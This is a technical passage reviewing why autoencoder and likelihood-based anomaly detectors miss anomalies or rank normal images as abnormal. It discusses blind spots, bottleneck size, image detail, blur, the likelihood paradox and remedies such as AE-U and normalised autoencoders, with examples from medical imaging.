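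A model can rebuild an image unlike any it was trained on because its decoder's output changes continuously with the code. Suppose the normal images have two pixels and cluster around (1,1) and (9,9). As the code moves from one cluster to the other, the output has to pass through intermediate images, possibly including (5,5). If the encoder maps (5,5) to the code that produces it, the model rebuilds it well, although no training image looks like it. A normal set that mixes frontal and side-view X-rays would have a similar gap between its clusters.

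Replacing every ReLU with a sigmoid is also impractical, because deep sigmoid networks are hard to train. Image autoencoders commonly use ReLUs inside the network and a sigmoid at the end to keep pixel values between 0 and 1. The final sigmoid stops brightness from extrapolating without limit, but many abnormal images have pixel values within that range.

### A non-digit that scores better than every real digit

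Bouman and Heskes tested such an image autoencoder on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained it on the digits 4, 5 and 7, compressing each image to a code of two numbers. With so small a code, they could search the whole area around the training codes on a grid. They decoded each grid point into an image, passed that image back through the autoencoder and measured the error.

The image at the code (−4.2, −5.2) shared some strokes with the training digits but was not a digit. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the best-reconstructed training image had an error of 8.47, about 600 times higher. Any error threshold high enough to accept even one training image would also accept this one. A second model, trained on the digits 0 and 1, reconstructed a blend of the two with an error of 0.022, compared with 1.61 for its best-reconstructed training image.

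These images came from the model's own decoder, which makes a low error easier to achieve because the encoder only has to return roughly the code that produced each image. The experiment shows that blind spots exist, but it doesn't measure how often real anomalies fall into them. Bouman and Heskes also report that the failure depended on the random seed and on which digits they treated as normal. In some runs, the regions of low error disappeared after one round of training and came back after the next. One such region in the 0-and-1 model contained a slanted 1, an unusual but normal digit that a detector should accept.

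Because of this instability, a detector may work well on every anomaly in a test set and still have a blind spot that training on normal images won't reveal. Someone with access to the model could also search for a blind spot and alter an image until the detector accepts it as normal.

### Real anomalies that models rebuild

Models also rebuild anomalies that nobody designed to evade detection. In *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, Yoon, Noh and Park (2021) trained an autoencoder on MNIST and found that it could rebuild plain black images, fragments of digits and handwritten characters from other alphabets. They call this "outlier reconstruction". The autoencoder could not rebuild a picture of a shirt, so it had not learned to copy every input. In *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly*, Gong, Liu and colleagues (2019) suggest that anomalies often share local patterns, such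 as edges, with the normal images. A network that can rebuild the strokes of a 4 can use them to rebuild an unfamiliar letter. By the same reasoning, a network that can rebuild the boundaries between healthy tissues may be able to rebuild the edge of a lesion.

Bercea, Wiestler and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, trained several models on about 700 healthy MRI slices from the middle of the brain. When they added artificial bright spots and texture changes to healthy test images, the plain autoencoder copied these into its reconstructions. On real scans, a plain autoencoder did no better than guessing at separating healthy brains from brains with widespread disease or with artefacts such as motion. Its AUROC averaged 0.474, although the test set contained only 30 healthy slices and 50 abnormal ones.

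In the same study, Bercea and colleagues tested whether models could locate 171 smaller abnormalities that experts had marked with boxes. They set each threshold to limit false positives on healthy scans to 5% and counted a lesion as found if the model flagged at least 10% of its box. The plain autoencoder found 21 lesions. A variational autoencoder found 79, but its blurry reconstructions caused many false alarms.

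### Narrowing the bottleneck

Some researchers blamed these misses on an "identical shortcut", in which the network learns to copy any input to the output. Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024) argue in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective* that a narrow enough bottleneck makes this copying impossible, so more complicated designs are unnecessary.

The proof by Cai and colleagues concerns the layers around the bottleneck. Let D be the number of features entering the bottleneck and k the length of the code. One layer multiplies the features by a matrix W₁ to produce the code, and the next multiplies the code by W₂ to restore D features. Copying every input would require W₁W₂ to equal the D × D identity matrix. That gives D² equations, but the two matrices contain only 2Dk adjustable numbers. Cai and colleagues conclude that copying is impossible if k is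 less than D/2. According to their *Supplementary Materials*, D was 1,024, so any code shorter than 512 numbers should prevent the network from copying every input.

A simpler argument proves a stronger result, that the product of W₁ and W₂ can equal the identity only if k is at least D. Multiplying by W₁ leaves at most k independent numbers, and multiplying by W₂ cannot add more. The proof treats the layers as linear, while the tested network has ReLU units after them, but the conclusion still holds because no continuous encoder can give a different code to every possible list of D numbers if the code is shorter than the list.

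Cai and colleagues recognise that a network unable to copy everything may still rebuild some lesions, and they address this with an argument about information. The entropy H(X) measures how much information is needed on average to specify an image X. The mutual information I(X; Z) measures how much the code Z reveals about the image. They treat an abnormal image Xₐ as a healthy image Xₙ with a lesion added, and require an ideal code to satisfy two conditions:

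I(Xₙ; Z) = H(Xₙ) and I(Xₐ; Z) = H(Xₙ).

The code should contain everything about a healthy image but only the healthy part of an abnormal one. Ordinary training encourages the first condition but not the second. Cai and colleagues therefore propose reducing the entropy of the code until it matches that of the normal images, which in practice means making the code shorter. If the code in the two-pixel example had a second number, it could store the difference between the pixels, and the model could rebuild (3,1).

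The table gives the AUROC for each code length tested on two chest X-ray datasets, RSNA and VinDr-CXR, and two brain MRI datasets. The abnormal images in RSNA show cloudy areas in the lungs, those in VinDr-CXR show 14 kinds of finding, and those in the MRI datasets show tumours.

| Numbers in the code | RSNA chest X-ray | VinDr-CXR chest X-ray | Brain Tumor MRI | BraTS2021 MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
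| 128 | 0.605 | 0.486 | 0.865 | 0.805 |
| 64 | 0.607 | 0.490 | 0.868 | 0.813 |
| 32 | 0.628 | 0.525 | 0.871 | 0.821 |
| 16 | 0.675 | 0.564 | 0.859 | 0.826 |
| 8 | 0.694 | 0.574 | 0.841 | 0.810 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.613 | 0.708 | 0.794 |
| 2 | 0.675 | 0.605 | 0.473 | 0.772 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.594 | 0.366 | 0.728 |

Shortening the code improved detection at first and then worsened it, as the theory predicts. The best length was 4 for both X-ray datasets, but 32 and 16 for the MRI datasets. Cai and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variety of healthy MRI slices, which show the brain at different heights. On the Brain Tumor dataset, a code of length 1 reduced the AUROC to 0.366, meaning the detector generally rated healthy slices as more abnormal than slices with tumours.

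A hospital with only normal images has no obvious way to find the best code length, and the choice matters. Using the best X-ray length on the Brain Tumor dataset would lower AUROC by 0.16. Cai and colleagues chose the best length using test results that included abnormal images, which they acknowledge as a shortcoming. This tuning also affects their comparison with more complex models. The plain autoencoder at its best length matched or beat three of them on every dataset, but the more complex models all used a code of 16 numbers, without tuning the length.

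### Why a short code is not enough

A model with a narrow bottleneck cannot copy every input, but it can still accurately rebuild some unfamiliar ones, so the detector misses them. Bouman and Heskes limited the code to two numbers to prevent copying, yet their model rebuilt an image that was not a digit almost perfectly. The two-pixel model has the shortest possible code and still rebuilds (100,100).

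A physics experiment gives the same result with anomalies that the model's decoder did not generate. In *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, the CMS Collaboration (2025) trained an autoencoder on simulated jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce at the Large Hadron Collider, with each jet described by eight measurements. The anomalies were simulated jets containing dark matter. With a code of six numbers, the AUROC was close to 0.5, and codes of two to five numbers gave similar results. The AUROC rose early in training, then fell back towards 0.5 while the error on normal jets kept improving. The team could see this only because it had simulated anomalies to test against.

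The entropy argument misses these failures because entropy measures how much information the code carries, not which images it can describe. One number is exactly enough to describe the normal two-pixel images, but it can also describe images far brighter than any of them. A code's length also doesn't determine its entropy, because a single number with many decimal places can in principle carry a great deal of information. Shortening the code helps limit what the model can rebuild, but it doesn't guarantee that the images it can still rebuild are all normal.

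### Too wide and too narrow

Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, describe both kinds of failure in terms of the model's learned range, the set of all images it can produce. A range that is too wide includes anomalies, so the detector misses them, while one that is too narrow leaves out some normal images, which cause false alarms.

Suppose there are two kinds of normal two-pixel image. In one, only the first pixel is lit, as in (4,0), and in the other, only the second is, as in (0,4). Plotted as points, the normal images lie on the two axes. Yamaç and colleagues call the two axes together the union, and this is the range the model should learn. They call the smallest flat space that contains both axes the join, which here is the entire plane. The meet is what the two kinds share, which here is only the black image (0,0).

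| Learned range | Score of the normal image (4,0) | Score of the abnormal image (1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Join: the whole plane | 0 | 0 |
| Union: the two axes | 0 | 0.5 |
| Meet: the black image only | 8 | 1 |

A model that can produce every image in the plane also reconstructs the anomaly, so it fails to flag the anomaly. If the model can produce only the black image, the normal image gets the higher anomaly score. Only a model restricted to the union of the two axes ranks the images correctly. A linear model cannot learn that union, because any flat space that contains both axes also contains the whole plane.

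Yamaç and colleagues tested this on artificial data with two kinds of normal example. A linear autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.456 with a two-number code and 0.422 with a one-number code. A ReLU autoencoder with a two-number code learned something close to the union of the two kinds and reached 1.000. Nonlinear units make this possible but do not guarantee it, as the failures on digits show.

The table's scores assume that the model always returns the closest image it can produce. Yamaç and colleagues point out that an ordinary autoencoder may not. Its error can then be larger than the distance to that closest image, so a real model may still flag an anomaly that is close to something it can produce. Their geometry describes an ideal case, but it explains why an intermediate code length worked best in the medical experiments.

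### Push-and-pull training

To keep the range from becoming too wide, Yamaç and colleagues train the model on deliberately altered images. They take a normal image x, add a disturbance to get x̃, and let the model rebuild x̃ as x̂. Alongside the usual reconstruction loss on unaltered images, they minimise

L = ‖x̂ − x‖ + max(0, α‖x̃ − x‖ − ‖x̂ − x̃‖).

The first term pulls the reconstruction towards the original image. The second pushes it away from the altered one until the distance between them reaches α times the size of the disturbance. Suppose the original image x is (2,2), the altered image x̃ is (3,1) and α is 1. A model that copies (3,1) has a loss of about 1.41 from each term, or 2.83 in total, while a model that returns (2,2) has a loss of zero.

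With α = 0, only the pull remains, and the method becomes a denoising autoencoder. Yamaç and colleagues also freeze the trained model and train a second, nested autoencoder on its codes with the same loss. This second stage is meant to remove abnormal features that the first stage leaves behind.

The method was tested on the digits 4, 5 and 7, with all other digits treated as anomalies. The baseline reproduces the autoencoder of Bouman and Heskes.

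| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Baseline, code of 2 numbers | 0.866 |
| Code of 9 numbers | 0.893 |
| Code of 9 numbers, denoising | 0.895 |
| Code of 9 numbers, push-and-pull | 0.897 |
| Push-and-pull with a nested stage | 0.909 |
| The same with a sparsity penalty | 0.928 |
| The same with a sparsity penalty and masking | 0.929 |

The AUROC rose from 0.866 to 0.929, but push-and-pull accounts for only part of this. The longer code alone added 0.027, which suggests that two numbers were too few to represent three kinds of digit. Adding push-and-pull to a single-stage model gained 0.004, less than the variation between random seeds. The nested stage and the sparsity penalty, which favours codes made mostly of zeros, added more, but nesting helped only when combined with push-and-pull.

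The benefit also depended on which digits were treated as normal. With 0, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 9 as normal, push-and-pull with a nested stage raised the AUROC from 0.704 to 0.816, while the sparsity penalty reduced the gain. With 1, 2, 5, 7 and 8 as normal, the AUROC rose only from 0.910 to 0.922. Much of this difference comes from the digit 1. Models trained on other digits tend to rebuild it well, so there was less to correct when 1 was normal.

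In a separate analysis of the model trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7, Yamaç and colleagues flagged an image if either its pixels or its codes had a high error. With thresholds that flagged about 5% of normal digits, this method still missed 87% of the 9s. A handwritten 9 can differ from a 4 or a 7 by only a short stroke, so its pixels closely match those of a normal image. A small lesion in an otherwise healthy scan is hard to detect for the same reason.

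### Earlier remedies

MemAE, a model by Gong and colleagues, limits what reaches the decoder. It learns a memory of typical normal codes (100 in the MNIST experiments). It compares each input's code z with every memory item mᵢ and passes the decoder a weighted average, ẑ = Σᵢ wᵢmᵢ, in which more similar items get larger weights. The weights are non-negative and sum to one, so the average stays within the region the memory items enclose. If the items in the two-pixel example run from 1 to 5, the model's output can be no brighter than (5,5), and (100,100) scores at least 9,025.

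A memory is less effective against blends of normal images, because it produces its codes by averaging stored items. Gong and colleagues warn that a complicated mixture of many items can still rebuild an anomaly, so they set small weights to zero, but this still allows mixtures of two or three items. Bouman and Heskes add that the memory makes normal images harder to rebuild and the model harder to train. In medical tests by Cai and colleagues, with codes of 16 numbers, MemAE did slightly better than a plain autoencoder on the X-ray datasets but much worse on BraTS2021, where it scored 0.639 against the autoencoder's 0.826.

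Another remedy keeps the reconstruction error and also checks whether the code is unusual. *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) uses the distance

D_M(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)),

where μ is the average code of the normal images and Σ describes how those codes vary. If normal codes average 3 with a standard deviation of 1, the code of (100,100) lies 97 standard deviations away. But if the normal codes form two clusters, their average falls between them, and a blend of the two may look more typical than any real image. The measure may also be of little use for disease. When Bercea and colleagues plotted the codes of one of their models, they saw two clusters that corresponded to two scanners, with healthy and diseased brains close together in each.

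Researchers train denoising autoencoders to remove artificial noise, in the hope that the models will also remove lesions. *Rethinking Structural Anomaly Detection* (2026) separates two abilities such a model needs: rebuilding normal images it has not seen, and moving abnormal images back towards the normal ones. The paper reports that the second ability extends surprisingly well from artificial damage to natural anomalies.

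Results on brain scans are less encouraging. In the study by Bercea and colleagues, a denoising autoencoder found 90 of the 171 local abnormalities, more than the plain and variational models, but only 31% of the cases with enlarged ventricles. It worked mainly on anomalies that resembled its training noise, and an enlarged ventricle is a change of shape that does not. *OCSVM-Guided Representation Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) objects to training on artificial anomalies in general, because they have to match real ones that nobody knows in advance. Push-and-pull shares this weakness, since its guarantees cover only the kinds of disturbance used in training. Yoon and colleagues also note that the noisy examples all lie close to normal images, so the training does not fix distant blind spots such as (100,100).

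Bercea and colleagues did better with a model called a reversed autoencoder. It is a variational autoencoder whose encoder and decoder train against each other, with an extra loss that makes the encoder's features of an image match those of its reconstruction. They also added perceptual differences and a contrast adjustment to the score. The model found 147 of the 171 abnormalities, including every case of enlarged ventricles. Without the extra loss it still found 128, compared with 82 for the existing model it builds on, so much of the improvement probably came from the new score.

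The normalised autoencoder of Yoon and colleagues addresses the cause most directly. They turn the reconstruction error l(x) into a probability density,

p(x) = exp(−l(x)) / Ω,

where Ω is the total of exp(−l(x)) over all possible images. Because the probabilities must add up to one, a low error on abnormal images uses up probability that the normal images need. During training, the computer searches for images that the model rebuilds well by starting from a trial image and repeatedly changing it to reduce the error, with some random noise. Each training step then lowers the error on real normal images and raises it on the images found by the search. If the search reaches (100,100), the model learns to rebuild it badly.

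The method depends on the search finding the blind spots, and its training is fragile. When the CMS Collaboration applied it to jets, the errors on both the real and the generated examples eventually grew out of control. A modified loss prevented this, but after a long period of improvement the detector again began to rebuild anomalies, and the loss did not reveal the problem. The team found that the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the generated examples would have to move to match the real ones, could serve as a warning because it rose sharply when detection began to fail.

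The CMS team then used this distance as the training loss. The new model trained stably and detected a wide range of simulated anomalies. It detected them best when the distance was smallest, so the team could decide when to stop training without seeing any anomalies. It worked equally well when every hidden layer was wider than the input, which shows that a detector can avoid unwanted reconstruction without a bottleneck. However, training can take up to ten times as long as for the earlier normalised autoencoder. Searching for blind spots is also far harder with scans, because each jet has only eight measurements, while even a small 64 × 64 scan has 4,096 pixels.

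## When the error measures image detail instead of unfamiliarity

A detector can miss a lesion even when the model replaces it with convincing healthy tissue. No autoencoder rebuilds healthy tissue perfectly, and images with many edges and fine textures are harder to rebuild than plain ones. The reconstruction error therefore depends on the amount of detail in the image as well as on the lesion.

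Suppose a 64 × 64 image contains a 36-pixel lesion, and the model reconstructs the lesion as healthy tissue, with an error of 0.3 at each of those pixels. The lesion adds 36 × 0.3² = 3.24 to the total squared error. The other 4,060 pixels are each off by 0.03, which adds 3.65, so the image totals about 6.9. Suppose a healthy image has more detail, and the model is off by 0.045 at each of its 4,096 pixels. Its total is about 8.3, so the detector ranks it as more abnormal than the image with the lesion.

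Without the lesion, the first image would have scored 3.7. The two images' scores therefore differ by 4.6 for reasons unrelated to disease, which is more than the lesion adds. For the first image to score higher than the healthy one, the lesion would have to cover 52 pixels or differ from healthy tissue by 0.36.

Scoring each image by its worst small patch would rank these two correctly, because the healthy image's error is spread evenly. In real images, the error is uneven and tends to be largest at edges. Suppose the model reconstructs the boundary between a dark tissue (0.2) and a bright one (0.8) one pixel from its true position. Each pixel along the boundary is off by 0.6, twice the difference at the lesion, and nine such pixels add as much squared error as the whole lesion.

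### How errors on healthy tissue hide a lesion

Meissen, Wiestler and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Using the Residual Error as Anomaly Score*, studied this problem by assuming at first that the model removes every lesion. Let x be the scan, x̃ the same scan as it would look without the lesion, and x̃ + e the model's imperfect reconstruction. The residual is |eⱼ| at a healthy pixel j and |xᵢ − x̃ᵢ − eᵢ| at a lesion pixel i. A healthy pixel outranks the whole lesion if

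|eⱼ| > |xᵢ − x̃ᵢ − eᵢ| for every lesion pixel i.

This happens easily when the lesion is about as bright as the tissue it replaced, because xᵢ − x̃ᵢ is then close to zero.

To find out which lesions disappear this way, Meissen and colleagues used MRI scans of 800 healthy young adults, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and an average of 0.446 inside the brain. In the middle slice of each test scan, they filled a disc of radius 20 pixels with a single brightness. To imitate a model that removes the disc perfectly but returns a slightly blurred brain, they blurred the original slice and subtracted it from the slice with the disc. They then used average precision to measure how well the residual ranked the disc's pixels above all others.

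Even slight blurring sharply reduced precision for discs with a brightness between 0.2 and 0.6, the range that contains most brain tissue. Discs brighter than 0.6 remained easier to detect because few healthy pixels are that bright. When the researchers adjusted the scans so that healthy tissue covered the whole brightness range evenly, precision fell across the whole range.

Texture made little difference to detection. Randomly shuffling the pixels inside the disc destroys the anatomy there but keeps the same brightness values, and the residual detected shuffled discs no better than uniform discs of average brightness. Discs of stretched or squeezed tissue were even harder to detect. Meissen and colleagues acknowledge that these artificial anomalies do not represent some diseases, such as those that change the size of a structure.

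The next experiment used trained models instead of the artificial blur. The models rebuilt the original healthy slices, and precision again dropped for discs with a brightness of about 0.4. The plain autoencoders performed like a heavy blur 5 pixels wide. The sharpest model, a VQ-VAE whose latent space had more dimensions than the slice had pixels, performed like a blur of 0.61 pixels. At this stage, models with larger codes did slightly better.

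The order reversed when the models received the slices with the discs, as they would in practice. Plain autoencoders with larger codes now did worse, and the VQ-VAE lost the most precision because it reconstructed the discs too. A sharper model therefore reduces the errors on healthy tissue but may also remove the error that marks the lesion. Cai and colleagues compared thirty detectors and found a similarly weak link between reconstruction quality and detection on X-rays, retinal photographs and skin images. A diffusion model with ordinary pixel-by-pixel noise gave the most faithful reconstructions on every dataset but the poorest detection overall.

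### Pixel brightness as a baseline

Bright lesions are the main exception to this blind spot, and they are common in the brain scans that researchers use for testing. On the BraTS2021 tumour scans, Cai and colleagues used each pixel's brightness as its anomaly score, with no model. The average precision for finding tumour pixels was 0.630, compared with 0.332 for a plain autoencoder. Of the reconstruction methods they tested, only a denoising autoencoder did better, at 0.755.

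For this test, Cai and colleagues chose FLAIR, the type of MRI most sensitive to tumours, which usually look bright on these scans. A model that reconstructs tissue at ordinary brightness leaves a large residual at any very bright spot, so it can do well without having learned much about healthy anatomy. Meissen and colleagues examined four brain MRI datasets and found that lesions tended to be brighter than healthy tissue in all of them. Good results on such datasets may not carry over to diseases that leave tissue at ordinary brightness.

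Brightness does not work as a general detector. When Cai and colleagues used it to rank whole chest X-rays, the AUROC was 0.458 on one dataset and 0.463 on the other, slightly worse than guessing. But it is a useful baseline because it requires no training, and a detector that cannot beat it on bright lesions adds little.

The autoencoder ranked whole BraTS2021 slices better than brightness did, with an AUROC of 0.826 against 0.668. Part of this advantage may also come from image detail. Cai and colleagues point out that slices from the middle of the brain contain more anatomy and more tumours than slices near the ends. A middle slice could therefore have a higher error even if it shows no tumour.

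### Blurred images that look more normal than sharp ones

If an abnormal image is easier to rebuild than a normal one, the detector can rank the normal image as more abnormal. Yamaç and colleagues demonstrated this with everyday video frames. They took 200 sharp frames and five increasingly blurred versions of each, so both sets showed the same scenes. They created the blur by averaging successive frames, which smears moving objects but leaves still ones nearly unchanged.

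One of their detectors was the variational autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. They did not retrain it on their own images. They measured its reconstructions by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which for pixel values between 0 and 1 is

PSNR = −10 log₁₀(mean squared error).

Each 10-decibel (dB) increase in PSNR means the error is ten times smaller. A plain autoencoder and a push-and-pull model were also trained on 8,693 sharp images.

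| Blur level | PSNR, variational autoencoder | AUROC, variational autoencoder | AUROC, plain autoencoder | AUROC, push-and-pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.59 dB | – | – | – |
| 0.2 | 29.11 dB | 0.355 | 0.727 | 0.608 |
| 0.4 | 30.84 dB | 0.217 | 0.658 | 0.760 |
| 0.6 | 32.85 dB | 0.111 | 0.673 | 0.921 |
| 0.8 | 35.22 dB | 0.053 | 0.770 | 0.992 |
| 1.0 | 37.01 dB | 0.035 | 0.572 | 0.999 |

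The variational autoencoder rebuilt the frames more accurately as they became more blurred. Its reconstruction quality rose from 27.59 to 37.01 dB, so its squared error was almost nine times smaller on the most blurred frames than on the sharp ones. Its code could not hold all the fine detail of a sharp frame, and blurring removed detail that it would have lost anyway. Its AUROC averaged 0.133 across all seven blur tests, including two on another video dataset.

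Reversing the score, so that low error marks an image as unfamiliar, would fix the blur results but make the detector miss noisy images. On photographs with added random noise, the same model had an AUROC of 0.998 with the original score, because it cannot reconstruct the detail that noise adds.

The plain autoencoder reconstructed the most blurred frames almost as well as the sharp ones, with a PSNR of 62.72 dB against 63.04 dB, so its scores separated them poorly. Push-and-pull training gave much better results on strong blur, but that training included artificially blurred images, some with motion blur. On the mildest blur, the push-and-pull model did worse than the plain autoencoder.

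Cai and colleagues also found a reversal on medical images. On Camelyon16, a set of small patches from microscope slides of tissue, the plain autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.368, so it generally rated normal patches as more abnormal than patches with tumour cells. The AUROC was below 0.4 at every code length they tried, from 1 to 128 numbers, and was lowest, at 0.301, with the longest code.

Cai and colleagues attribute the difficulty to tumour cells differing from normal cells mainly in shape, which a blurry reconstruction cannot show. The scores were probably reversed because the normal patches contained more fine texture, although the study did not test this. Two diffusion models that produced sharper reconstructions, AnoDDPM with simplex noise and AutoDDPM, usually scored tumour patches higher than normal ones, with AUROCs of 0.706 and 0.807. Reconstruction quality is thus more closely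 linked to detection on tissue slides than it generally is elsewhere.

### The likelihood paradox

Even models that can calculate the probability density of an image show these reversals. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tested it on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. Glow is a flow model, a reversible network that converts images into numbers that follow a simple probability distribution, so it can calculate the exact density of any image.

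The results are in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher density. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and images of house numbers 2.389. Each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. On average, Glow gave a house number a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a photograph of the kind it was trained on. Images of a single uniform colour had an even higher density, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

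The same reversal appeared with a variational autoencoder and with PixelCNN, a model that predicts an image one pixel at a time. Averaging five Glow models did not help, and stopping training early would not have helped either. The reversal occurred in only one direction, as a Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to the photographs. According to *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026), the AUROC of a flow model on this pair of datasets can fall below 0.1.

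Medical signals can produce the same effect. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) tested a density model on EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Resampling smoothed the recordings, and the model consistently gave the smoothed recordings higher likelihoods than ordinary ones. The most heavily altered recordings had the highest likelihoods. The model also gave high likelihoods to recordings with completely flat channels, so a detector of this kind could fail to flag a recording from a disconnected electrode.

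### Why simple images get high density

A simple model shows how an image can have a high density and yet almost never occur. Suppose a 64 × 64 image consists of 4,096 independent pixel values, each from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance one. Then

log p(x) = −(4096/2) log 2π − ½‖x‖².

The density is highest for a uniform grey image, where every pixel is zero. But a random image x from this distribution nearly always has a squared length ‖x‖² within about 270 of 4,096. The grey image therefore has about e²⁰⁴⁸ times the density of a typical image. A rule that flags only low densities would accept it, even though sampling from the distribution would practically never produce it.

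Nalisnick and colleagues explain the house numbers in a similar way. For a restricted kind of flow model, they approximated the difference in average log density between the foreign and the familiar images. In the simplest case, with one pixel, equal means and a Gaussian model of variance σ², it is

(σ²_familiar − σ²_foreign) / 2σ².

The result is positive whenever the foreign images vary less than the training images. The house-number images have roughly the same average pixel values as the CIFAR-10 photographs but a smaller variance. As the formula predicts, moving the pixel values of either dataset towards mid-grey increased the likelihood of its images.

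A more general formula separates how simple the foreign images are from how badly the model describes them. If the foreign images follow a distribution q, and the model's density is p_θ, then

average log p_θ(x) = −H(q) − KL(q ‖ p_θ).

The entropy H(q) is low for simple, predictable images, and the KL term is large if the model fits them poorly. Foreign images score higher than familiar ones when their lower entropy outweighs the model's poorer fit. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that this happens particularly when the foreign images are simpler than the training images.

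Researchers still disagree about the cause. The Gaussian example assumes that the foreign images are possible but extremely rare under the true distribution. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) assumes instead that the two kinds of image never overlap. A house number should then have a true density of practically zero among the photographs, so the model is wrong to give it a high one. This mistake can persist because probability is density multiplied by volume. Simple images occupy a very thin region, so the model can give that region a high density and still almost never generate an image from it. *Resultant* (2024) describes the reasons as unresolved.

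### Correcting the likelihood

One correction subtracts an estimate of the image's complexity. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) tested the effect of complexity by averaging random noise over increasingly large blocks, from single pixels up to one uniform colour. The likelihood depended strongly on the block size. Simplicity also accounted for most of the variation in likelihood on real images.

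*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains the resulting correction. A standard lossless compression program shrinks the image file, and the compressed size L(x), in bits per dimension, serves as the measure of complexity. The corrected score is

s(x) = −log₂ p(x)/d − L(x),

where d is the number of values in the image. Suppose a photograph needs 3.5 bits under the model and compresses to 5 bits, while a house number needs 2.4 and compresses to 3. Their scores are −1.5 and −0.6, so the house number now correctly scores as more abnormal. *Resultant* points out that complexity cannot explain reversals between images that are equally complex. The correction is also unlikely to reveal a small lesion, which hardly changes the size of the file.

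Another correction trains a second model on background patterns and uses the ratio of the two likelihoods, so that whatever raises an image's likelihood under both models cancels out. The geometric explanation is a reason to also check the local intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways the model allows an image to vary. A high density with a low dimension indicates that the image lies in one of the thin regions where the model's density is misleading.

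Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, instead flag inputs whose likelihoods are unusually high or low compared with those the model gives to familiar data. Their test detected the foreign images in several of the hard cases from their earlier work. The same idea would suit reconstruction error, where an unusually low error could reveal strong blur. It would not help with the 36-pixel lesion, because the image containing it scored 6.9, between the two healthy scores of 3.7 and 8.3.

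### Dividing by the expected error

Another remedy is to judge each pixel's error against the error that is normal for such a pixel. AE-U, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2020, is an autoencoder that returns two numbers for every pixel, the rebuilt value x̂ᵢ and an expected squared error σᵢ². Its training loss at each pixel is

(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²/σᵢ² + log σᵢ².

A large σᵢ² makes the first term smaller but the second larger. The loss is lowest when σᵢ² equals the average squared error for that kind of pixel, so the network learns to predict larger errors at edges and in fine texture. The anomaly score is the first term alone.

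This corrects the ranking in the opening example. In the detailed healthy image, the network predicts an error of 0.045 everywhere, so every pixel scores 1 and the image totals 4,096. In the image with the lesion, it predicts 0.03. The 4,060 healthy pixels score 1 each and the 36 lesion pixels score (0.3/0.03)² = 100 each, for a total of 7,660.

The correction fails if the network also predicts a large error at the lesion. If it predicted an error of 0.3 there, each lesion pixel would score only 1, and both images would total 4,096. Training on healthy images determines neither the error the network predicts for a lesion nor how it rebuilds one.

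Cai and colleagues tested AE-U alongside autoencoders that used structural similarity (SSIM) or perceptual loss instead of squared error. The last row of the table gives average precision for finding tumour pixels, and the other rows give AUROC for whole images.

| Dataset | Squared error | AE-U | SSIM | Perceptual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSNA chest X-ray | 0.675 | 0.865 | 0.809 | 0.875 |
| VinDr-CXR chest X-ray | 0.564 | 0.769 | 0.545 | 0.753 |
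| Brain Tumor MRI | 0.859 | 0.944 | 0.927 | 0.957 |
| LAG retinal photographs | 0.790 | 0.808 | 0.676 | 0.856 |
| ISIC2018 skin images | 0.745 | 0.701 | 0.770 | 0.684 |
| Camelyon16 tissue | 0.368 | 0.606 | 0.380 | 0.761 |
| BraTS2021 MRI | 0.826 | 0.830 | 0.803 | 0.851 |
| BraTS2021 MRI, tumour pixels | 0.332 | 0.222 | 0.257 | 0.448 |

AE-U greatly improved the ranking of chest X-rays and corrected the reversal on tissue patches, though 0.606 is still a weak result. It was worse than squared error at locating tumours within a brain slice. This may be because it predicted large errors around the tumours and so reduced their scores. AE-U may therefore help a hospital flag whole images, but its anomaly map may be a poor guide to where the lesion is.

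### Other measures and deformation correction

SSIM did not correct the reversal on tissue. It is sensitive to lost texture, so it can penalise a blurry reconstruction of healthy tissue even more than squared error does.

Perceptual loss detected anomalies better than SSIM on six of the seven datasets, even though its reconstructions were visibly distorted. Its anomaly maps also had fewer scattered false alarms in healthy areas. However, they tended to mark regions larger than the lesion, and healthy pixels had scores well above zero, which would make the maps hard for a doctor to interpret.

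Deformation correction deals with misplaced boundaries. It estimates how to shift and stretch the reconstruction to line up with the input before subtracting one from the other. In the earlier example, moving the boundary by one pixel would remove the errors of 0.6 along it and leave the lesion's error of 0.3 as the largest. Bercea and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in 2023. Cai and colleagues mention it but did not test it in their benchmark.

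The correction can also hide disease that changes the shape of an organ. If a patient has enlarged ventricles and the model reconstructs them at normal size, a flexible enough deformation can stretch the reconstruction to match the image, and the residual disappears. Limiting the deformation reduces this risk but leaves larger alignment errors uncorrected. Another 2023 method, by Liu and colleagues, uses the deformation as a second measure alongside the reconstruction error. This could preserve evidence of an enlarged ventricle, since the stretching needed to match it would be unusually large.

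## Building a score from contrastive feature distance

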